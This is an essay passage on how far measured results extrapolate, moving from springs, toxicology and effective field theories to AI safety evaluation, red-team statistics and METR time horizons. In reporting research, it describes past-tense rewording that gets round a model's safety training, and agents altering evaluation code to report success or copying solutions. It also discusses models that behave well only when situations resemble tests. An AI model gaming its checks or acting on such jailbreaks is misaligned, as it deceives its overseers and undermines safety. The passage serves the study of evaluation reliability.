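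The spring from the first section shows how much such facts can add. Its five readings said nothing about where it would deform. But suppose that its owner knows it is a steel coil with wire of thickness d = 0.8 millimetres, a coil diameter of D = 12 millimetres, and steel that starts to yield at a shear stress τ of about 700 newtons per square millimetre. A standard engineering formula gives the load at which the wire yields as roughly

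F = πd³τ/(8D),

which is about 12 newtons. She can therefore trust the straight line at 8 newtons and distrust it at 50, without hanging anything heavier than 5.

She has relied on other people's tests of steel, and their inferences rested on further facts that someone also had to learn by induction. Norton accepts this, but he thinks inductive inferences support one another like the stones of an arch, so none has to stand alone. Whether or not this answers Hume, a more practical problem remains. In 1900, the assumptions that seemed to justify using Newton's laws at nine-tenths of the speed of light included the assumption that motion leaves mass unchanged. This was false, and the physicists who relied on it had no way of telling it apart from the true ones.

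In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the American philosopher James Woodward calls a relation between two quantities *invariant* if it continues to hold under some range of interventions, though not necessarily all. An *intervention* on one quantity is a change that can affect the second only through the first. A falling barometer predicts storms very reliably, but the relation breaks under intervention, because pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring on a storm. Hooke's law is invariant for this spring up to 12 newtons, since anyone who adds a weight within that range gets the stretch the law predicts. The law explains the stretch at 5 newtons even though it fails at 13.

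This distinction helps people recognize a kind of extrapolation that can be easy to miss. Someone who sets a barometer needle by hand to a reading it has often shown stays within the tested range of readings, but leaves the conditions in which those readings predicted the weather. Invariance is less useful for deciding how far to extrapolate. People learn that a relation survives an intervention by intervening or by knowing the mechanism, so Woodward's account does not by itself justify extending the law to loads that nobody has hung.

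The problem is worse in medicine, where researchers often study animals to learn about people. To know that a result in rats applies to humans, they must know the relevant mechanism is similar in both. But if they already knew how it worked in humans, they would not have needed the rats. Daniel Steel, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), calls this the extrapolator's circle.

Steel's solution is to compare the two mechanisms only at the stages where they are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by a mould that grows on nuts and grain. It causes liver cancer in rats at doses that mice tolerate. In both animals, enzymes in the liver turn the poison into a compound that damages DNA, and other enzymes then make that compound harmless. Mice do this second step much faster. Researchers can therefore test samples of human liver tissue to see how well people do it, without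 giving anyone the poison. People turn out to be more like rats in this respect. Comparing a late stage, such as the damage to DNA, is especially useful because if it is similar in both species, most differences at earlier stages no longer matter.

This breaks the circle if the researchers know the mechanism's main stages and know that no other route leads to the same effect, but they don't always know this. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had had heart attacks, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. In a large American trial, two of the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but more patients died taking the drugs than taking a placebo. The doctors were right about one stage of the mechanism but had missed another effect of the drugs.

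Still, the circularity objection is weaker than it seems. To justify an extrapolation from rats to people, researchers need only know more about the two together than about people alone. Partial knowledge of the target can be enough, just as the owner of the spring needed only three numbers about it.

### Theories that estimate their own error

Physicists can sometimes do better than compare mechanisms, because a theory may come with an estimate of its own error. An *effective theory* describes what happens at low energies without describing whatever may exist at higher ones. Physicists first decide which particles the theory contains and which symmetries it obeys. They then write down every interaction that these allow, in order of importance. Heavier particles that they don't know about affect the results only through the strengths of these interactions, and the less important ones come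 with higher powers of E/Λ. Here E is the energy of the process and Λ, the cut-off, is the energy at which something new must be taken into account. A prediction then looks like

A[1 + b(E/Λ)² + c(E/Λ)⁴ + …],

where b and c are numbers that physicists expect to be around 1. Anyone who keeps only the first term expects an error of about 1% when E is a tenth of Λ. The theory supplies the rate of growth that the tester in the third section had to assume.

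The standard example of a theory that implies its own limit is the theory of beta decay that the physicist Enrico Fermi published in 1934. In beta decay, a neutron becomes a proton and emits an electron and an antineutrino. Fermi treated this as happening at a single point, with a strength given by a constant G. In the units particle physicists use, G is measured to be 1.166 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻² (1 GeV is 1,000 MeV), so 1/√G is an energy of about 293 GeV. In Fermi's theory, collisions become more probable as their energy rises, and at several hundred GeV the calculated probabilities become impossibly large. The theory therefore implied that it would fail by roughly that energy. Newton's laws of motion contain no constant from which anyone could have calculated the speed at which they fail.

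Fermi's theory failed sooner, because the neutron emits a heavy particle, the W boson, which turns into the electron and the antineutrino. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, found the W in 1983, and its mass corresponds to 80.4 GeV. At low energies it travels such a short distance that the process seems to happen at a single point. Fermi's theory in effect has a factor of 1/M², where M is the mass of the W, while the newer theory has 1/(M² − E²). Fermi's value is therefore too small by a factor of 1/(1 − E²/M²), ignoring some complications close to 80 GeV.

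| Energy involved | Error expected from a cut-off of 293 GeV | Error from the W at 80.4 GeV |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 MeV (most available in neutron decay) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 106 MeV (most available in muon decay) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 8 GeV | 0.07% | 1% |
| 40 GeV | 1.9% | 33% |

The estimate had the right power of E but was too small by a factor of 13 at low energies, and by more than that at 40 GeV. This is because G fixes only a ratio. In the newer theory

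G = √2 g²/(8M²),

where g measures how strongly the W interacts with other particles. Its value is about 0.65. If g had been ten times smaller and G the same, the W would have appeared at 8 GeV. A physicist who knows only G can work out roughly the highest energy at which something new must happen, but a lighter particle that interacts weakly could turn up well below it.

Fermi's theory also failed in a way that was unrelated to high energy and that no estimate of this kind would have revealed. Its original form conserved parity, but experiments in 1956–57 showed that beta decay does not. The list of allowed interactions is complete only if physicists have chosen the right symmetries, and Fermi, like everyone else, had assumed that parity was one of them.

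The physicist Sean Carroll uses effective theories to argue that we already know completely the laws of physics underlying everyday life. He means the laws describing the known particles and forces, together with general relativity for gravity that is not too strong. He doesn't claim that anyone could derive biology from these laws, or that they hold inside black holes. He argues that quantum field theory, the framework in which physicists describe particles, connects different processes involving the same particles. If an unknown particle could noticeably push the atoms in a person's body, collisions between ordinary particles could also produce it, and experimenters would have found it. Anything still undiscovered must therefore be too heavy, too short-lived or too weakly interacting to matter in everyday life. Sensitive measurements of the forces between ordinary objects similarly limit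 any new long-range force.

This is a better argument than an appeal to past success, because it explains why tests in a collider bear on a kitchen table. But it assumes that quantum field theory itself holds at the kitchen table, as Carroll acknowledges, and it can't show that. Physicists also have some reason to be careful with the estimates, since similar reasoning about the energy of empty space gives a figure more than fifty powers of ten too large. An effective theory of gravity leads one to expect errors at high energies and very short distances, but if MOND is right, the standard theory of gravity fails at accelerations far below those in a laboratory. That would not affect predictions about a kitchen table, but it would show that errors can grow in a direction the usual expansion doesn't account for.

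### Do the laws hold where nobody has arranged for them to?

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubts that success in a collider supports claims about kitchens at all. In *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws* (1994), she borrows Otto Neurath's example of a banknote blown across a square in Vienna. Physicists cannot predict where it will land. Most would say that the wind exerts a force on it, that force still equals mass times acceleration, and that the calculation is merely too hard. Cartwright asks what justifies this answer. Mechanics has models for falling balls and planets, and it works very well for things that resemble them. This success shows that mechanics is true in its domain, but in her view it doesn't show how large that domain is. The banknote may lie partly outside it, under laws of a different kind. She calls this picture a patchwork.

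She suspects that many scientific results depend on conditions that people have built. Pulses of light in an optical fibre normally spread as they travel, until neighbouring pulses blur together. Some pulses keep their shape over long distances because another effect of the glass narrows them exactly as much as they spread, but this happens only if the fibre matches the laser's power and frequency. When researchers first tried it, in 1980, the fibres and lasers they had happened to match. Someone who had seen only those might have thought that stable pulses were a general property of good glass fibre.

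*For Fundamentalism*, by the philosopher of physics Carl Hoefer, defends universal laws. Hoefer was impressed that physicists can solve the basic equation of quantum mechanics exactly for the hydrogen atom and obtain the colours of light it emits. He sees no relevant difference between a hydrogen atom in a spectrometer and one floating in a living room. Everything around us consists of the same few kinds of particle, so the simplest hypothesis is that the laws that govern them in one place govern them everywhere. He also complains that Cartwright asks for too much. If physicists may claim a law only where they have a worked-out model, they must explain car engines and cheesecakes particle by particle before saying that the law applies to them.

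In a reply printed with Hoefer's essay, Cartwright denies that she limits theories to the laboratory. She would apply a theory wherever its concepts can correctly describe everything relevant to the outcome, which goes well beyond the cases already worked out. But a hydrogen atom in a living room is subject to different influences from one in a spectrometer, and Hoefer assumes that the theory can describe all of them.

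Hoefer's argument seems stronger for the banknote than Cartwright allows. The equations of fluid flow come from applying Newton's second law to small volumes of fluid. Researchers have used them to simulate thin plates that flutter and tumble as they fall, and the simulated motions were much like the measured ones. Nobody has done this for a crumpled note in a gusty square, but these plates are more like the note than a cannonball is. Each such success moves the boundary Cartwright draws, and so far untidiness has not made the law fail in any of these cases.

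Cartwright's argument is stronger against anyone who wants to rely on present laws in conditions that are new in kind. Hoefer believes that quantum mechanics is false, though close to the truth in many settings, and that general relativity needs replacing too. The universal laws he defends are ones that physicists have yet to discover. He concedes that if current physics were final, Cartwright's view would be the more accurate. Even if universal laws exist, that gives an engineer little reason to trust a particular current law in an untried case.

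Cartwright observes that people often avoid the problem by changing the case. An aeroplane flies predictably because engineers build it to fit models they know will work, whereas the banknote has to be taken as it is. The owner of the spring could also change her case. Hooke's law will not hold for her spring at 50 newtons, but according to the formula for the spring's limit, one made with wire twice as thick would not yield until about 94 newtons.

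## In what ways can the use of an AI system fall outside its evaluation?

Unlike aeroplane builders, developers of large AI systems can't calculate in advance how a design will behave. To make a language model, a program that responds to text with text, they adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well on training examples. Nobody writes down a rule that the finished system follows. The *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from more than a hundred experts, notes that researchers often can't trace how a particular input leads to a particular output (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). No one can yet give the numerical assurances about an AI system's behaviour that older safety-critical industries often require. An evaluator therefore can't work out where a system will start to fail in the way the spring's owner could from the properties of its wire.

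Developers also replace an AI system every few months, often before anyone has built up a long record of its use, whereas astronomers had two centuries to test one law of gravity. Lessons from the old version may well hold for the new one, since the two usually share much of their design and training, but assuming so is a further extrapolation. AI systems are more like Norton's wax than his bismuth, because two products with the same name can differ in composition.

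### Six dimensions of the tested range

*External validity* is the degree to which a result holds for people, tasks and settings other than those studied. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) ask whether evidence about an AI system extends to the populations, circumstances, time periods and workflows in which people will use it. An evaluation's tested range has at least six dimensions.

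The most obvious way is that users may enter different kinds of input from those tested, depending on who they are. Bengio and colleagues report that rewording a harmful request in the past tense, so that it asks how people used to do something, can get past a model's safety training. Evaluators who had only used the present tense would probably not have thought to list tense as a condition of their tests. Similarly, a doctor testing a medical chatbot will describe the relevant symptoms, while a patient may leave out an important one.

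Conversations and tasks also vary in length. Bengio and colleagues find that leading systems still have trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. A system that has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers would complete 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and less than 1% of five-hundred-step tasks. Real systems sometimes recover, so this calculation can't replace the measurements on long tasks discussed in the next section.

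A system's *affordances* are the tools, permissions and time that people give it, which determine what it can affect. For example, a company might test an office assistant that can only draft emails, and later let it send and delete them. Even if the assistant makes mistakes no more often than before, its mistakes can now reach customers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) warns that developers may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions and components of the deployed system. Control over a system can therefore weaken even if its capabilities haven't increased.

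An AI system may be used many more times than it was tested, which matters even if each use closely resembles a test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for only one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but a deployment with ten billion prompts would contain about a hundred.

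The world changes after an evaluation. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that a coding assistant trained in January has no information about software libraries released in March. Attackers also learn from one another which requests work.

Finally, someone may change the system itself after it is evaluated. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so repeating the benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

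Evaluators can't test every combination of these conditions. With only five settings on each of the six dimensions, there would be 15,625 combinations.

### Systems that keep learning after release

Developers normally train a language model, freeze it, evaluate it and release it, so until the next update, users get the model that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers what would happen if a model instead kept adjusting its internal numbers in response to its users.

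An imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot refuses to write malicious software when evaluators ask for it. After release, some users object to its refusals, and many of them are security professionals with a legitimate reason for asking. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies its users, it will gradually refuse less often, even if nobody attacks it. Neural networks also tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones, and CodeBot's safety training is stored in the same parameters as everything else it has learned. After six months, CodeBot may no longer behave like the version that was evaluated.

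If a spring changed a little with every load, the result of a test at 5 newtons would eventually become unreliable even at 5 newtons. Repeating CodeBot's evaluation would help, but CodeBot might also learn from the evaluations and come to behave well only in situations that resemble them.

In January 2026, the post described this kind of learning as still some way off for the most capable models. Some systems already keep notes on past conversations or look up documents without changing their internal numbers. This is easier to correct because someone can delete a harmful document. But the notes and documents become part of the input, so a frozen model may still behave differently after six months of use.

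### A bound on the error in use

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases on which a system was trained or tested and those it meets in use. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much harm such a shift can do to a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on the email of existing users and then given to a new user. Leaving out a term for sampling error, the theorem reads

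error in use ≤ error in test + ½d + λ.

The error in test is the fraction of existing users' messages that the filter gets wrong, say 2%.

The distance d measures how different the new user's email is from that of existing users. Any two filters the developer could have trained disagree about some fraction of existing users' messages and some fraction of the new user's. Half of d, say 15%, is the largest difference between these two fractions across all such pairs of filters.

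The last term, λ (lambda), is the lowest total error that any single filter has across both sets of email. If the filter with the lowest total gets 2% of existing users' messages wrong and 3% of the new user's, λ is 5%. The developer's filter will therefore get at most 2% + 15% + 5% = 22% of the new user's messages wrong.

The limit comes from comparing the developer's filter with the best one. Each is wrong about 2% of existing users' messages, so they disagree about at most 4% of them. For the new user's messages, that share can be at most 15 percentage points higher, or 19%. The best filter is wrong about 3% of the new user's messages, so the developer's filter is wrong about at most 22%. The actual error may be much lower.

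The developer can estimate d without knowing which of the new user's messages are spam. Roughly, she trains another classifier to tell the two sets of email apart, and the better it does, the larger d is. But λ includes an error rate on the new user's email, which she can't estimate without a sample of those messages labelled as spam or not. With enough labels to do that, she could measure her own filter's error directly and would hardly need the theorem.

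λ can be large even when the distance is small. Suppose the new user receives the same mix of messages as existing users but disagrees with them about whether newsletters are spam, and newsletters make up 20% of the mail. The distance is zero, but λ is at least 20%, because any filter that is right about a newsletter for one side is wrong for the other. The developer's filter, which has a 2% error for existing users, will misclassify 18% to 22% of the new user's messages. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) says more generally that bringing two sets of data closer together may not be enough if no single model does well on both. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), people often treat λ as tiny, but it can become substantial when developers process the data to make the two sets look alike.

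The theorem is less useful for large language models, which do far more than sort cases into two classes. The distance d also grows with the flexibility of the type of model considered. If two classifiers of that type agree on every test case and disagree on every case in use, half of d is 100% and the theorem sets no limit. A very flexible type will include such a pair whenever test cases can be recognised as tests, and AI systems can increasingly recognise them, as a later section explains.

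### No failures in 3,000 trials

Even without a distribution shift, an evaluation can miss failures because they are rare. If a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system has probability p of failing on each trial, the usual 95% upper limit on p after n trials without a failure is the value at which the probability of seeing no failures is 5%. This is close to 3/n when n is large. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is about 0.1%, and a system that fails 0.1% of the time would fail about 10,000 times in ten million uses. To lower the limit to one failure in ten million, the evaluators would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

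*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this calculation to tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful outputs. The table gives the probability that a system with a given rate of harmful outputs produces none during the test. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

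| True rate of harmful outputs | Chance of none in 520 prompts | Chance of none in 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance to about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | almost 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Kaur rejects the conclusion that such tests are close to worthless. If 520 prompts produce no harmful output, the odds that a system's rate of harmful outputs is 0.5% rather than 1% rise by a factor of almost 14. The odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. A clean result is therefore good evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones.

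These figures assume independent trials, but people often write test prompts by varying a small number of templates. If 3,000 prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. The prompts are then worth only about 880 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 0.34%, or 34,000 failures in ten million uses. (The correction is approximate.)

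What evaluators count also matters. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts led its Claude 2 model to give a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that readers therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

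The calculation applies to deployment only if the trials resemble the uses. A system that fails on every request in Portuguese could pass 3,000 trials in English and then fail almost every time in Brazil. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that a failure rate describes a model on a particular distribution of prompts. Their estimates varied substantially when they changed either the model or the distribution.

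### Forecasting rarer failures

Evaluators can learn more from trials without failures by measuring how close each one came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query it refuses a thousand times might still get a dangerous answer on the next attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that a single response shows a given behaviour. They mostly measured it for one fixed harmful sentence. They could calculate the sentence's probability without waiting for it to appear, because the model assigns a probability to each successive word.

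One forecasting method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It then plots the logarithm of the fraction of queries that exceed each score, fits a straight line to the ten points, and extends the line to rarer queries.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves from 8 to 4 when queries are ten times rarer. If the line stays straight, the exponent will keep halving, so one query in 10,000 will reach 10⁻² and one in 100,000 will reach 10⁻¹. The highest probability the developer saw in the test was one in 10,000, but the developer should expect the worst of 100,000 queries to produce the behaviour about one time in ten.

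Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe system.

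The largest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test, because checking a forecast means running all the queries it covers. The researchers thought the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. That may be true, but the straight line is untested over that range. Wien's formula also fitted well until Rubens and Kurlbaum measured at longer wavelengths.

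The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that people may start using it in new settings. Schwarzer and Niekum add that a test set can be unrepresentative even when the distribution is the same. If one query in 10,000 is of a certain kind, a test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none, but a deployment of 100,000 will contain about ten. If that kind is unusually dangerous, a line fitted to the other queries will be too low.

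Using real prompts that had been marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, although they extended the line from 250 prompts to only 2,050. They propose training the model itself so that its highest scores follow the line. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60.

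Other methods make rare failures more common during the test, then correct for this. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model to produce harmful responses more often, then weighting each response by how likely the original model was to give it, so a response that the altered model gives a thousand times as often counts for a thousandth as much. Eshra and colleagues instead approach the worst prompts in stages. If each stage keeps the worst tenth of the prompts and generates new ones that are at least as bad, four stages reach behaviour that only one prompt in 10,000 would produce. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they generated their prompts artificially and warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment.

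### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is an *evaluation gap*, meaning that tests before release do not reliably show how AI systems will perform in the real world. One reason is that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to measure. For instance, a model can answer some multiple-choice questions by using shortcuts, so its score is misleading even within the tested range. Other problems appear only in use. In one medical study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous responses in a set of more than 300,000 real interactions. Evaluators also can't foresee every way a system might fail, because people use it in so many ways.

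Kaur sets three conditions for inferring a system's behaviour in use from a safety test. *Statistical sufficiency* requires enough trials to detect the failure rates that matter. *Distributional validity* requires the test inputs to represent those in deployment. *Structural generalization* requires the system's good behaviour to extend beyond the particular prompts in the test.

To check distributional validity, Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, so they do not represent ordinary use. They might still represent real attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

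Testing structural generalization requires different kinds of prompts. If a system refuses 99% of the original requests but only 60% of reworded versions, testing more of the originals will not reveal the weakness. Kaur recommends that developers report results on reworded requests and unfamiliar types of attack alongside the main score.

All three conditions require the test inputs to be numerous and varied enough, but none accounts for changes to the system itself. A developer could meet all three for an assistant that only drafts emails, then replace the underlying model or let the assistant send emails. The evaluation would then no longer describe the system in use.

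## Do measurements of AI capability hold beyond the tasks tested?

Tasks in real use can differ from those in an evaluation, and length is one of the easiest differences to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures it with a figure called the *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them use tools and act over many steps, usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

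### How METR computes a time horizon

In January 2026 METR expanded its collection of tasks from 170 to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it pays skilled people to make an attempt and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task several times. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve, like the one Simonoff fitted to the Challenger's O-rings, to the agent's successes and the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

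P = 1/[1 + (t/h)ᵇ],

where P is the probability that the agent succeeds, t the time a human needs, h the 50% time horizon, and b a measure of how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent should complete 94% of one-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

Even within the tested range, this curve predicts single tasks poorly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, a difference that task length does not explain.

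METR also chose human testers who, like the agents, did not know the project beforehand. It therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

### The longest tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs some tasks that the agent usually completes and others that it usually fails. The best agents now complete nearly everything in the collection. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and only five take 16 hours or more. The lengths of most of the 31 are also uncertain, because METR (2026) had timed people on five of them and estimated the rest.

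METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. In May, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

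Cheating makes the problem worse. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes agents changing evaluation code so that it reports success, and copying solutions from a project's later history. METR checks for cheating and rescores the runs where it finds it. Its estimate of the horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those runs. The highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, while the upper end of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview is about six times the lower end. An interval calculated under one scoring rule leaves out the uncertainty about which rule to use, much as the intervals Draper criticised left out uncertainty about the model.

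The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, which METR did in November 2026 when it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The added tasks extend the tested range, but METR only estimated how long people would need for them.

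### Extending the trend to later years

METR's best-known finding is that horizons grow exponentially. If they double every T days, they grow by a factor of 2^(d/T) in d days. Using this trend to predict the horizon of a future model requires extrapolating in time, in addition to any extrapolation to longer tasks.

The result depends heavily on which years one uses to estimate T. In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods. The last two columns of this table extrapolate each one two years forward from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model whose horizon METR then put at 320 minutes (5.3 hours).

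| Period fitted | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 13 times | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48 times | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 295 times | 1,570 hours |

Seventy hours is less than two working weeks, and 1,570 hours is about nine months of full-time work. These projections differ by a factor of about 22, while the ends of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5, 2.8 and 12 hours, differ by a factor of about four. Over two years, the choice of period therefore affects the projection more than the error in the starting point does.

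Estimates from the most recent period use the fewest models and depend on METR's choice of tasks, though that period may best resemble future conditions. When METR revised its collection of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the horizons of older models went down (one version of GPT-4 lost 57%) and those of recent models went up (GPT-5 gained 55%).

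In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. He found that difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed most of the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, so growth in those years may look faster than it was.

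Errors in the human times affect METR's time horizons more than the rate at which they grow. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A plausible systematic error could more than double or halve every horizon, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. This would not hold if METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and progress would look slower than it is, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

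The forecasts have now had an early test. From late November 2025 to early September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the three doubling times imply growth from 5.3 hours to about 15, 24 and 48 hours. METR's result for GPT-6 Astra, a working week or about 40 hours, favours the fastest trend. The comparison is rough, because METR measured GPT-6 Astra on a different collection of tasks, and because the slowest trend would reach 33 hours if Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon had been at the top of its interval. Forecasters who relied on the longer trend seem to have guessed too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts an earlier forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

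Success over nine months is weak evidence of how long the growth will last. METR considered fitting an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, but rejected it because horizons show no sign of slowing. However, the early part of such a curve looks exponential, and METR points out that small differences in the data would greatly change the estimate of the final level. As with the spring and its stop, the measurements so far can't distinguish a trend that continues from one that slows later.

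The growth could also speed up. METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself. If that is right, a doubling time fitted to earlier years reflects a research process that has since changed. Outsiders can't check these estimates because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

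### Predicting large models from small ones

Developers can also extrapolate in the amount of computation they spend on training, which has a more direct effect on a model than the date does. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its *loss* measures how badly it does this. For each word, one takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and then averages over the text. A *scaling law* relates the loss L to the training computation C, often in the form

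L = aC⁻ᵇ + c,

where a, b and c are numbers fitted to smaller models, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation one used.

OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it fitted this formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on code that was not in the training data. Few of the extrapolations in earlier sections were accurate so far beyond the tested range.

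A model's loss is not enough to predict what it can do. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. If larger models get each step right 80%, 90% and then 99% of the time, they complete 11%, 35% and 90% of the tasks. Testing only the smallest model would give little warning that the largest would reach 90%. Multiple-choice tests add another complication, which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024. A model's answer depends on the probability it assigns to the right option compared with the wrong ones, and the probabilities of the wrong options don't follow simply from the loss.

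In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho collected existing results and found that performance had followed a smooth law on 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%. On the others, performance was erratic, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or got worse as models improved at predicting text. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

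Jakub Krajewski and colleagues at Apple replied later that year in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted accuracy directly from the training budget instead of predicting the loss first and converting it to accuracy. They argued that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple power law as the training budget grows, provided the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed. They tested this on models with up to 17 billion parameters.

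The two findings are compatible. Krajewski and colleagues showed that a developer can predict some benchmark scores well if the training method stays fixed, and Lourie, Hu and Cho showed that a trend may not hold when the setting changes. Developers of leading models keep changing their methods. Many now add a long period of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards correct answers. A scaling law fitted to the earlier stage of training doesn't cover this added stage.

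### From benchmarks to open-ended work

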